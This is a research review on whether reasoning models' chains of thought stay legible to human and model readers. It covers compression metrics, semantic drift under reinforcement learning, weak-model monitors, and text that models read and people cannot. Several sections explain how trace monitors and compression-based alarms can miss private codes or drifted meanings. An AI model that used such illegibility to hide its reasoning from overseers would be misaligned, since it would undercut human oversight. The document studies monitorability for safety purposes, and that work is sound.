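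The OpenAI researcher originally blamed the repeated words on reinforcement learning for capabilities, but changed position after looking at versions of o3 from before its safety training. In those versions, the extreme repetition was mostly absent, but the drift in meaning was already there. o3's safety training included supervised fine-tuning on traces, which seems to have made the repetition worse.

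If that is right, the strangest passages from o3 are poor evidence about length penalties or outcome rewards, because another stage of training produced them. The skeptic also concludes that, because training directly on traces made o3's less readable, it is risky to assume that similar training explains why other companies' traces are more readable. The skeptic still maintains that o3's traces from before safety training were harder to read than other models' traces, even without the repetition.

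The number of independent cases is also uncertain. Several later OpenAI models use the same odd vocabulary as o3. The essay suggests that OpenAI trained them partly on o3's traces. If so, they inherited the words and shouldn't count as separate evidence. The essay also predicts that OpenAI will eventually get rid of these words, since they bring no benefit.

Public evidence suggests that the drift in o3 is real. It is much less certain that such drift is normal for outcome-based training, because that claim rests mainly on one family of models and on training details that the companies haven't released.

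### What would separate the explanations?

Efficiency, imitation and drift predict different things, and the experiments that would tell them apart are not exotic:

| Change | If shorthand saves tokens | If the model imitates notes | If meanings drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the length penalty | Shorthand fades | Note-like style remains available | Odd usage continues |
| Change how text splits into tokens | Abbreviations change to suit the new tokens | Abbreviations stay the same | No clear prediction |
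| Repeat training with new random seeds | All runs get shorter | All runs use forms found in human notes | Different runs produce different odd words |
| Write the trace out in ordinary English | Token count rises | Token count may barely change | Token count may barely change |

Some of the cells already have partial answers. Without a penalty, Clark and colleagues' small model behaved as the drift column predicts, with each seed developing differently. With a penalty, it behaved as the efficiency column predicts. The 92-token passage from DeepSeek fits imitation better than efficiency. The tokenizer test may be the most revealing of the four. If a developer made "Dg" one token and "Dog" two, a model that was economizing should write "Dg" more often, while the usage of a model that was copying people's habits shouldn't change.

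A convincing experiment would train the same reasoning model with and without a length penalty, using several seeds, and save copies of the model before reinforcement learning, after it, and after safety training. People reading the traces could then track their length and what particular words refer to. Academic groups can do this with small models. Companies that train large models probably already have most of the saved copies they would need.

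## Can a compression number show whether a reader shares the code?

Whether someone can read a trace depends on the reader as well as the trace. An ordinary compression ratio depends only on the trace and the compression program, so it is the same for a mathematician as for someone who reads no English.

Information theory has had this limit from the start. Shannon acknowledged at the beginning of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that messages often have meaning, but he considered this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telegraph designer needs to know which messages people might send and how likely each one is, but not what the messages refer to. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, a commentary on Shannon's theory, Weaver notes that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. He adds that the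 engineering side of communication may still have some bearing on meaning.

### The cost of wrong expectations

Shannon's four-letter source shows where the reader comes in. The writer produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Suppose the reader expects D to be the most common letter and A and B to be the rarest:

| Letter | Writer's probability | Reader's expectation | Bits if expectations were right | Bits for this reader |
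|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |

The source's entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, as before. The cross-entropy weights this reader's costs by the writer's probabilities, because those determine how often each letter actually turns up:

cross-entropy = (1/2 × 3) + (1/4 × 3) + (1/8 × 2) + (1/8 × 1) = 2.625 bits

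This reader's wrong expectations add 0.875 bits per letter. You can check this on the string ABACABAD, which takes 14 binary digits in Shannon's code. A code designed for the reader's expectations would use 0 for D, 10 for C, 110 for A and 111 for B. The same string would then take 21 digits, or 2.625 per letter. A reader who treated all four letters as equally likely would need only 2 bits per letter, so confident wrong expectations can take more bits than having no expectations.

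The same split works for any writer and reader. If the writer uses a symbol with probability p and the reader expected it with probability q, then the reader's surprisal is

−log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂(p/q)

Averaging over what the writer produces turns these three terms into the cross-entropy, the entropy and the KL divergence:

H(p, q) = H(p) + Σ p log₂(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy depends only on the writer's probabilities, so the reader's expectations affect only the KL divergence. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the expectations match the probabilities exactly.

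A program like gzip compresses a text using patterns it finds in that text, so it estimates the entropy and mostly leaves out the mismatch with a human reader. Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto note in *Language Trees and Zipping* that the output of LZ77, the string-matching method inside gzip, approaches the entropy of the source as the text gets longer. According to Baronchelli, Caglioti and Loreto in *Artificial sequences and complexity measures*, the error shrinks slowly, like (log log L)/log L for a text of length L, which falls by only about a fifth between 10,000 characters and a million. They put gzip at about 2 bits per character for English, compared with Shannon's estimate of 0.6 to 1.3. That excess is also a mismatch, but it comes from gzip's limits and would be the same for any reader.

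### A cipher with the same ratio

A letter-substitution cipher replaces every letter with another according to a fixed rule. The four-letter example can be read as the output of such a cipher. Suppose the original text began DCDBDCDA, and the writer swapped A with D and B with C, so that it now begins ABACABAD. Its entropy is still 1.75 bits per letter, but a reader whose expectations were right for the original text now needs 2.625 bits per letter.

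The same thing happens with gzip's method on ordinary text. Here is the fragment of a trace from earlier, followed by a version that moves each letter one place along the alphabet:

- check x=3; check x=4; check x=5;
- difdl y=3; difdl y=4; difdl y=5;

The repeats are in the same places in both versions, so DEFLATE writes 14 literals and two back-references for each. With the fixed Huffman code, both take 19 bytes, a ratio of 0.59. If the program built a code for each text, the sizes might differ by a few bytes because each code would have to describe a different set of letters. Comparing each version with a shuffled copy wouldn't distinguish them either, since shuffling affects both in the same way.

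Shannon proved more generally that if one device re-encodes a source's output and a second device can undo the change exactly, the entropy per unit of time stays the same. The theorem requires only that the second device exists, so the result holds whether or not the reader has one.

A determined reader could still break this cipher. There are about 2⁸⁸ ways to rearrange the alphabet, so finding the right one takes about 88 bits of evidence. If English is 50% redundant, each letter provides about 2.35 bits, and 38 letters should be enough in principle. Redundancy can therefore help a reader recover a code, but this works because the solver already knows English well enough to recognize the right answer. A trace whose symbols stand for whole ideas would give the solver less evidence.

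### Would a perfect compressor do better?

Gzip misses many patterns, but even a compressor that found them might not distinguish readable text from unreadable text. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given text and stops. A million repetitions of "wait" and the first million digits of π both have very low Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can find the shortest program, even in principle. Benedetto and colleagues treat file compressors as practical approximations of Kolmogorov complexity.

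Even this ideal can't detect the cipher. To output the scrambled text, a program can produce the original and then apply the key, so

K(scrambled) ≤ K(original) + K(key) + a small constant

The key takes about 11 bytes, however long the trace is. The same argument works in reverse, since a program can also unscramble the text. If the best possible compression of a 10,000-byte trace is 3,000 bytes, the best possible compression of the scrambled version will be within a few dozen bytes of that.

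Kolmogorov complexity does depend on the programming language, or "reference machine", in which someone writes the program. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every text x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

This is because you can write an interpreter for V in the language U, then run the shortest V program on it. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on the text. For a very long text, it adds almost nothing to the average program length per character, so theorists can usually ignore it.

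Reasoning traces aren't always long enough to make the constant in the invariance theorem negligible. A reader who doesn't know a writer's conventions needs a codebook, which serves much like an interpreter. For "E1 s5 T15", a minimal codebook might read "E1=3x+5=20; s5=subtract 5; T15=3x=15". The abbreviation has 9 characters and the codebook has 36, so the codebook is 80% of the total length. If the same codebook served for 100 lines of that length, its share would be less than 4%. The theorem holds in both cases, but in the first, the constant accounts for most of what the reader needs.

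As a rough real-world example, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) represents 223 traces from a software-engineering benchmark with short codes that a judge assigned from a shared list of failure types. The coded version is about 18 times smaller under gzip if the list is counted once for the whole collection, while the median reduction is 9 times if each trace has to stand alone. These are different kinds of average, and the codes summarize the traces rather than copy them exactly, but the gap shows how much the ratio can depend on who already has the codebook.

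The same work shows that a dense code can look very predictable. Based on token frequencies alone, the judge's written explanations had an entropy of 8.36 bits per token, compared with 4.29 for the bare codes and 5.58 for a version designed to stand alone. Length doesn't explain the difference, because samples of the explanations cut to similar lengths still had 7.4 to 8.1 bits. The few codes recur often, so each is easy to predict even though it stands for a much longer description.

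### Six cases

The table compares several kinds of trace with ordinary prose about the same problem, assuming that researchers use windows of equal size:

| Kind of text | What happens to the ratio | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| A loop in plain English | Falls sharply | Anyone with enough patience |
| Standard mathematical notation | Often rises, but can fall if long equations recur | Anyone who has learned the notation |
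| A private abbreviation used once | Rises slightly, if at all | Someone with the key, or a lucky guesser |
| The same abbreviation used throughout | Falls as the abbreviation recurs | Someone with the key, or someone who works it out from many examples |
| Omitted steps | Often rises, because steps tend to repeat parts of earlier lines | Someone who can redo the missing work |
| Familiar words with new meanings | Barely changes | Only someone who knows the new meanings, though others may think they understand |

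Neither a high nor a low compression ratio is a reliable sign of unreadable text. Standard notation and missing steps can both raise the ratio, but a mathematician might prefer the notation and be unable to fill in the steps. A low ratio could come from a loop or from a private language that the model uses consistently.

Private abbreviations cause the most trouble for anyone using the ratio to look for shorthand. If a model always wrote "blick" instead of "check" in the earlier example, the ratio would fall from 1.20 for one line to 0.39 for seven, exactly as it did for "check", because both words have five letters and recur in the same places. Once a model uses its own words consistently, the compression program can copy them in as little space as English ones.

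Consistent use also gives a human reader more chances to work out what "blick" means, but the ratio falls in the same way whether or not the reader succeeds.

### The ratio as an alarm

A defender of compression ratios can reply that developers could compare ratios over time instead of diagnosing a private code from a single number. If they know a model's normal ratio on a fixed set of problems, a sudden change could be a reason to read the traces. Wu and colleagues tracked redundancy across checkpoints (saved copies of a model at different points in training), which makes this comparison possible. Kaiser and colleagues similarly recommend follow-up tests, such as loop detection or a rule for stopping early, when a model writes long traces with a low density factor.

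This is a good use for a cheap number, although an alarm may be weak evidence by itself. Suppose that 5% of checkpoints have started to develop a private code, and that the ratio shifts noticeably in 80% of those. Suppose it also shifts in 30% of the other checkpoints, because training has removed double-checks or changed how much algebra the model writes. The chance that a checkpoint with a shift has a private code is then

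(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.12

The alarm raises the probability from 5% to 12%, which may well justify reading some traces, but about seven out of eight alarms would still be false. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

An unchanged compression ratio is less informative than a changed one, because a model could swap one set of words for another, or keep its words and change their meanings, without changing the ratio.

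### Starting the compressor on human text

A stronger reply is to give the compression program some of the reader's expectations. Benedetto and colleagues do this by putting reference text in front of the text they want to measure, so that the program can copy from it. To measure a new text b against reference text A, they compress A alone, then A followed by b, and subtract:

Δ(A, b) = compressed size of A and b together − compressed size of A

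This estimates the total cross-entropy of b for a reader whose expectations come from A. To separate out the mismatch, they do the same with reference text B from the same source as b:

mismatch per character = [Δ(A, b) − Δ(B, b)] / length of b

*Algorithms for Estimating Information Distance with Application to Bioinformatics and Linguistics* describes the same logic. Compressing one text with a code optimal for another gives a length equal to the first text's entropy plus the KL divergence, so subtracting the entropy leaves the divergence.

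For reasoning traces, A could be human solutions to similar problems and B could be other traces from the same model. Without reference text, "check x=4;" and its scrambled version, "difdl y=4;", compress to the same size. If the reference text is "check x=3; ", adding "check x=4;" takes 30 bits, because the program can copy the first eight characters. Adding "difdl y=4;" takes 80 bits, because there is nothing to copy. With a reference text in the same cipher, "difdl y=3; ", the scrambled version would also take 30 bits. Its estimated mismatch is therefore (80 − 30)/10 = 5 bits per character.

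The method identifies languages well. Benedetto and colleagues tested it on 100 texts in ten European languages, and in every case the closest match was another text in the same language. They report that it works quite well on samples as short as 20 characters. It also matched 84 of 90 texts by 11 Italian writers to the correct writer.

"Language Trees and Zipping" describes the extra bits as a measure of how hard a native speaker of one language would find a text in another. But the program also distinguishes between Italian authors, and someone who can read Pirandello can usually read Svevo too. Since it can detect differences in style that hardly affect comprehension, a trace might score as a mismatch only because it is more informal than the reference solutions.

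Benedetto and colleagues used translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to build a family tree of more than 50 languages. *Algorithms for Estimating Information Distance with Application to Bioinformatics and Linguistics* suggests that this worked because the translations all have the same content, so differences between them mostly reflect the languages. The closest equivalent for traces would be to compare human and model solutions that follow the same method. Otherwise, a proof could seem to be written in an unfamiliar code just because its method is new.

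### Limits of reference text

A compressor that starts with reference text doesn't keep its original expectations. As it works through the trace, it can also copy from earlier parts of the trace, so it gradually adapts to the model's style. Baronchelli and colleagues give a rough formula for the length at which this takes over:

L_b ≈ L_A^α, where α = h / (h + d)

Here L_A is the length of the reference text, h is the entropy of the new text and d is the mismatch between the two texts. Suppose the reference text has 32,000 characters and h is 2 bits per character. If the mismatch is 0.5 bits, α is 0.8 and the program adapts after about 4,000 characters. If the mismatch is 2 bits, α is 0.5 and it adapts after about 180 characters. The measurement therefore stops reflecting the original reader sooner when the trace differs more from the reference text.

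Researchers can avoid this by measuring short excerpts, starting again with the reference text for each one. They also have to allow for gzip's 32,768-byte window. If the reference text filled the window, gzip would lose access to the beginning of that text as soon as it started on the trace. *Clustering by compression* kept its texts within the limit when it used gzip to compare languages.

The estimate can also be plainly wrong. Khmelev and Teahan, in *On an Application of Relative Entropy*, object that Benedetto and colleagues' formula can give negative numbers, though a true KL divergence is never negative. They also cite a test with 82 authors in which gzip did much worse than other compression programs, and worse than a simple model that predicts each letter from the one before. These are good reasons to use a different program, but they don't undermine the idea of measuring a text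 against a reader's expectations.

A language model is the obvious alternative, since it has already been trained on a great deal of human text and its parameters can stay fixed during the measurement. Massoli and colleagues used a frozen reference model to measure their models' traces. The original traces had stretches of near-zero surprisal, while the traces trained with a surprisal penalty mostly stayed above about 0.2 nats per token. Massoli and colleagues interpret this as a higher rate of information. That is plausible, given that their sample traces are in clear English, but surprisal to an outside model includes both the writer's entropy and the mismatch between the writer and that model, so traces that had become more foreign to the reference model could produce the same result.

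### Familiar words with new meanings

Reference text helps only if a change in the code changes the text, and semantic drift may not change it. In Sullivan and Koller's example, dog grooming costs $100, with a 30% discount for new customers. The model writes that the cost of the dog is $100 and that the total cost of the dog after the discount is $70, then correctly concludes that the grooming costs $70.

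"The cost of the dog is $" is ordinary English, and human solutions to a problem about buying a dog might well contain it. If it appears in the reference text, DEFLATE can copy all 24 characters in at most 27 bits instead of 192. The copy takes the same number of bits whether "the cost of the dog" means the price of the animal or the price of a haircut.

The reason is easiest to see if you treat each word as coming with an intended meaning. The total mismatch between writer and reader then has two parts:

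KL(words and meanings) = KL(words) + average KL(meanings, given the words)

A compressor processes the trace and the reference text only as strings of characters, so it can estimate the KL divergence for the words but not for their meanings. Suppose the writer uses every phrase exactly as often as the reader expects, in the same contexts, but always uses "the cost of the dog" to mean the grooming. If the reader gives that interpretation a probability of 1/16, the divergence in meaning is 4 bits each time the phrase appears, while the divergence in the words is zero.

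A language model that had read the problem might find "dog" less likely than "grooming" in that sentence, so it could catch some drift. But once "the cost of the dog" had appeared in this sense a few times, further uses would be less surprising. People can catch some cases too. In another of Sullivan and Koller's examples, one character has 2 fewer jewels than another, who has 25, and the trace contains "2 - 25 = 23". The model seems to have followed the word order of the English phrase. Anyone who checks the subtraction will notice the error, although the line contains the same characters as "25 - 2 = 23".

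Sullivan and Koller's definition of language drift covers more than the words of the trace. It compares how people and models would write both the trace z and the final answer y for a problem x:

drift = average over x of KL(human(z, y | x) ‖ model(z, y | x))

This also splits into two parts, one for the trace and one for the answer given the trace. The second part is relevant to meaning because a model that reaches a different answer from the one people would reach after the same reasoning may be interpreting the words differently, though it may also just be better at the problem.

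The order of the two distributions matters. This formula measures the extra bits needed to encode human text using the model's expectations, whereas a person reading a trace brings human expectations to the model's text. Suppose people use "so" and "thus" equally often, while a model writes "so" 99.9% of the time and "thus" otherwise. For that choice of word, the drift is 3.98 bits in Sullivan and Koller's direction and 0.99 in the other, but neither figure implies that anyone would have trouble understanding "so".

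This affects how to interpret one of their theorems, which proves that limiting drift also limits the reward a model can earn. The proof relies on people sometimes giving wrong answers. A model that never erred would have infinite drift under this definition, even if it wrote every trace in clear English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still counts as drift. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a highly accurate model has to be hard to read.

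### Repetition, familiar form and shared meaning

A measurement might describe a trace at three levels. The simplest is repetition, meaning how much of the text recurs within the trace. An ordinary compression ratio measures this fairly well, with suitable controls for length. The ratio does not depend on the reader, so it is the same for "check" and "blick".

Familiar form means that a particular reader would expect these words in this order. It can be estimated by comparing the text with reference text or by measuring its surprisal under a separate language model. The answer depends on the choice of reader, as it should, since a page of algebra is familiar to a mathematician but not to a six-year-old.

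*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents a way to train a stronger "senior" model so that its traces stay legible to a weaker "junior" one. It compares how often the two models use each token and tests whether the junior model can predict the next token. The gap in token usage, calculated with a symmetric measure related to KL divergence, was 37% smaller than with a standard form of reinforcement learning. Of the tokens whose frequencies the standard method had shifted most, 91% moved back toward the junior model's usage. These results suggest that the senior model kept a familiar vocabulary and style, but a word can return to its usual frequency while still referring to something unusual.

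A reader and writer share meaning when they use the same words for the same things. To measure this, researchers need to compare the words with something outside the text, such as the facts of the problem or the model's next action. They could ask a reader which price "the cost of the dog" refers to, or have the reader predict the model's answer from part of its trace. A reader who confidently predicts the price of a puppy has misunderstood the trace, even if every sentence looked normal.

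## Can other models read the traces that look dense?

Testing whether people can predict a model's answer from part of its trace is slow and expensive, so several research groups have used other language models as readers. They measure legibility by what the reader can do with a trace, such as finishing the problem, guessing the answer, spotting a mistake or taking over halfway. In these tests, short traces with little repetition are often less useful to weaker models. Conclusions about people are harder to draw, because models can use some text that people can't.

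### Finishing a stronger model's problem

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models. The problems came from competition math (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and the logic puzzles in law school admission tests (LSAT). To test a trace, the study showed a weaker model the problem and the beginning of the trace, let the model write up to 1,024 more tokens, and graded its answer. The study then repeated this, adding three more sentences of the trace each time.

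The weaker models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion). The test used only problems that all the large models had solved, so a trace heading for a wrong answer could not be the reason a reader failed.

The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weaker models' average accuracy across all the cut-off points. Suppose a weaker model sees a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of each trace, and answers correctly 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% of the time. The score is 55%. If every useful step came at the end of the traces, the model might be right 20%, 20%, 20% and 100% of the time, for a score of 40%.

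Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly useful information is spread through the trace. For each problem, the researchers record how far into the trace the reader first gets the right answer, in steps of 2%. The score is the entropy of these positions, rather than of the trace's words, divided by the maximum possible entropy, log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64 bits. If half of the first successes come at the 10% mark and half at the 90% mark, the entropy is 1 bit and the score is 18%. If they are spread equally over all 50 marks, the score is 100%.

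The researchers compared these scores with three measures of efficiency. Length is the number of tokens or sentences. Redundancy is the share of sentences very close in meaning to an earlier one, as measured by a small model that turns sentences into vectors. This can catch paraphrases that a file-compression program would miss. Backtracking is the number of steps that another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled as dropping or revising an earlier approach.

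These are the results on MATH for six of the 12 models:

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Redundancy | First-order transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 593 | 11.3% | 39.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 9.5% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 79% | 1,318 | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 27.0% | 60.0% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 13.2% | 57.7% |

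GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and wrote the shortest and least repetitive traces, but its traces were the second least useful to weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces were the most repetitive and the most useful. The repetition may have helped, or it may be a side effect of writing out more steps. The researchers didn't test this by removing the repeated sentences.

The paper's abstract goes further and ranks the traces of the highest-performing and most efficient models lowest for transfer utility. Across all the models and datasets, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. The abstract's description fits GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which had the next-highest accuracy after the two GPT-OSS models, came first and third for transfer, so a highly capable model can evidently write traces that help weaker models.

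### How much of this is length?

Longer traces were generally more useful, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and first-order transfer utility. This is partly because the test cuts traces by percentage. Half of an average GPT-OSS-120B trace on MATH is about 290 tokens, while half of an average OpenReasoning-32B trace is about 2,240, so a model reading the OpenReasoning-32B trace gets nearly eight times as much text at the same cut-off point.

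Length matters a lot to how well readers do with a trace, but it doesn't explain everything. After the researchers adjusted for length, the new ranking of models still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. Because a model often reaches the answer early in a long trace and then double-checks it, they also recalculated the scores using only the parts of traces before the correct answer first appeared. The average correlation with the original ranking was 0.84. In the table, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill wrote traces of almost equal average length, but readers did 12 points better with QwQ-32B's.

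In a comparison of frontier models, Luo and colleagues found that one model produced the shortest and least compressible traces, and that weaker readers used its traces least well. Trace length confounds this comparison too. Shorter traces leave more for the reader to work out, and they also tend to have higher compression ratios whatever their style, so the ratio and the reader's difficulty may be related only because both depend on length.

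### Checking is different from finishing

A monitor has to judge whether a trace is correct, which is a different task from continuing it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tested this by giving small models complete traces and asking them to flag the wrong ones. In one version, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through a correct trace and carried it through to the end. In the other, the reasoning models had made the mistakes themselves.

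On MATH, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with high transfer utility. For inserted errors, the correlation between a model's transfer utility and the share of flagged traces that were wrong was 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length. For natural errors, it was 0.87, but only 0.48 after the same adjustment. GPT-OSS-120B's own mistakes were especially hard to catch. The monitors' F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed errors into a number from 0 to 1, fell from 0.83 on errors inserted into its traces to 0.47 on its natural errors. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the score fell only from 0.93 to 0.80.

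The pattern did not hold on GPQA. The correlation for inserted errors was 0.77, but it fell to −0.09 after adjusting for length. The researchers suggest that a small model can recheck a line of algebra but not a chemistry fact it never learned. This would limit human monitors too, since someone who knows no biochemistry would find it hard to verify even a readable sentence about an enzyme.

The paper also tested whether existing reward models give higher scores to traces that weaker readers can use. A reward model is a language model that scores other models' outputs, often for use in training. On 1,761 problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved, the correlation between an individual trace's score and its first-order transfer utility was between −0.09 and 0.02. Training a model to score well on these reward models would therefore do little to encourage traces that weaker models can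 follow.

### What the drift theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about language drift, which they measure as a KL divergence from human writing. The theorems assume that the vocabulary is finite and that texts have a maximum length. They also assume that both people and models have at least a tiny probability of writing every possible trace and answer, and that the possible answers to a problem aren't all equally likely to be correct.

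The first theorem states that outcome-based reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift. Its proof uses a mixture of the starting model and an imaginary model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, then gives the best answer. Giving the imaginary model more weight never lowers the reward. When it has 90% of the weight, ordinary human traces are a tenth as likely as before, which adds about log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to the drift. At 99%, the increase is about 6.6 bits, and it grows without limit as the weight approaches 100%.

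A real training run may never come close to producing such a model. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

The second theorem gives a limit on how far a model can drift from human language during supervised fine-tuning. It assumes that training never takes the model further from its training texts than it was at the start. Those texts are a fixed distance from human language, so the model's distance from it is limited too. The limit may be high, though, and a model trained to imitate strange traces will learn to write strangely. Sullivan and Koller note that a particular fine-tuned model could drift further than one trained with rewards.

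The third theorem is that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. The theorem doesn't establish how much higher, so keeping a trace readable might lower accuracy by 20 percentage points or by 0.01. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers will have to accept more drift as they try to improve models' performance. That conclusion depends on the size of the loss in accuracy, which they haven't measured.

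### Guessing the answer without the question

The experiment in the same paper tests a narrower idea, that reinforcement learning causes drift mainly when a task is new to the model. Training only has to bring out existing behavior if the model can already do the task, but otherwise the model has to discover new behavior, which may include new ways of using language.

Sullivan and Koller trained small base models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. They used outcome-based reinforcement learning for some runs and supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's worked solutions for others. They trained each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

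Three other small models then read the traces. They saw the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of a trace, and had to guess the number the writer would submit. A guess counted if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The readers never saw the question, so they couldn't ignore the trace and solve the problem themselves, as a reader could in the transfer utility test.

The two columns on readers in the table give the area between the legibility curves for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, using versions of the models with closely matched accuracy. A negative number means that the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

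| Model | Best accuracy, reinforcement learning | Best accuracy, fine-tuning | Outside readers | Readers from the other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's traces harder to follow, but not Qwen's. This fits the hypothesis, because Qwen could already solve many of the problems. Before training, its first answer was right 41% of the time, but it then went on to invent and answer new questions. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma started at 6% or less, so they had much more to learn.

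The last column comes from a second test, in which the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training read each trace. Llama and Gemma runs trained with reinforcement learning were worse at following each other's traces than fine-tuned runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, a developer couldn't count on another run of the same model to monitor a trace, even if it had trained on the same problems. However, the fine-tuned runs had an advantage because they had all imitated the same solutions.

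The test is a limited measure of language, because a trace that leaves its last calculation until the final line will be hard to guess from, however clearly it is written. The idea about new tasks also rests on three small models and one dataset, and only Qwen already knew the task. Sullivan and Koller say the drift they saw is much milder than in some frontier models' traces.

The sample traces they print also don't look like shorthand. One problem is to find what John pays for two pairs of $60 shoes for each of his three children. The fine-tuned Llama model solves it in two short lines. The version trained with reinforcement learning mentions the three children three times in its first sentence. Several of its other traces restate each quantity in a formula beginning "The number of". These traces are probably more repetitive, and so more compressible, than the fine-tuned model's, so a developer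 who watched only for rising ratios could miss this kind of drift.

### Training with a weaker partner

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* makes a weaker model part of training instead of testing legibility afterward. The two models, a senior and a junior, both start as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but only the senior learns. They write each solution together, and a coin flip before each word decides which model writes it. The senior is rewarded only if the joint solution is correct, so reasoning that the junior can't continue tends to go unrewarded. The researchers chose words rather than sentences because a senior could otherwise keep control by never ending its sentence.

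After training, the two models took turns writing one line each on four sets of math problems. The table gives the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, for the senior alone and for the two models together. The last column is the junior's average surprisal when reading the senior's own traces.

| Training | Senior alone | With the junior | Share of solo score kept | Junior's surprisal per token |
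|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% | 0.129 nats |
| Standard, stopped at step 120 | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% | 0.114 nats |
| Standard, strong KL regularization | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% | 0.114 nats |
| Tandem | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% | 0.118 nats |

The tandem model lost almost no accuracy when it shared the work, and alone it was about as accurate as the model with standard training. The accuracy figures have standard errors of roughly 2 points, so the gap between 54.74% and 52.40% isn't decisive by itself, though the tandem model led on all four problem sets. The result suggests that a model can stay compatible with a weaker reader without losing much accuracy. This is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's third theorem, which allows the loss to be very small.

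Traces from two of the other methods had slightly lower surprisal under the junior model than the tandem model's traces did, but those models did worse when paired with the junior. The strongly regularized model stayed close to the junior's usual output and lost more than 5 points of accuracy as a result. Surprisal can detect unfamiliar wording, but here it didn't identify the traces that worked best with the junior.

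The pair's success doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* warns that the two could also succeed by dividing the labor, correcting each other's errors, or reasoning partly independently. The junior is also unusually well suited to reading the senior's traces, because it is an exact copy of the senior from before training, an advantage a person doesn't have.

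### Strange passages in useful traces

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) evaluated the legibility of traces from 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in the final answer. Claude models' traces were more legible. Among models with the same kind of training, larger ones tended to produce less legible traces. Traces were also less legible on harder questions.

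Cutting off the reasoning at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%. Jose takes this as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to the answer. But the cut also shortens the trace, and a model may do worse simply because it has less room to reason. A fair comparison would remove the same amount of readable reasoning. Jose considers explanations for the strange text including hidden messages, leftover tokens that no longer do anything, and accidents of training.

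These findings seem to conflict with the transfer utility results. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two of the models that Jose found often illegible, ranked third and fourth out of 12 for how much their traces helped weak models. The choice of problems may explain this, because the transfer test used only problems that all the large models had solved. Those were probably the easier ones, and Jose found that illegibility increases with difficulty. Weak models may also be able to skip a few odd phrases in a long trace and use the rest. A good average score for usefulness doesn't rule out unreadable passages on the hardest problems, where a monitor may be needed most.

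### Text that models can read and people can't

The clearest evidence of a gap between what humans and models can read comes from Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. They asked models to rewrite documents for another language model in as few tokens as possible, ignoring human readers. The prompt encouraged any mixture of languages, mathematical symbols and emoji, as long as another model could understand the result without a codebook. They call this text BabelTele.

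In one small test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote ten long passages into compressed BabelTele versions. Each passage had three multiple-choice questions. Paid university students answered fewer questions correctly from the BabelTele versions than from the originals, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. Gemini was reading its own compressed text, though, which could have made the task easier.

Zhu and colleagues dealt with that problem in a larger test, where six models read each other's BabelTele and answered 214 questions. When GPT-5.4 had compressed the text, every reader kept between about 96% and 99.5% of its accuracy on the original. With Kimi's versions, readers kept only 74% to 81%. Kimi scored 68.7% on its own compressed text, while Gemini scored 77.1% on it. If Kimi had been using a private code, it should have been the best at reading it. It seems more likely that Kimi left out information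 that no reader could recover.

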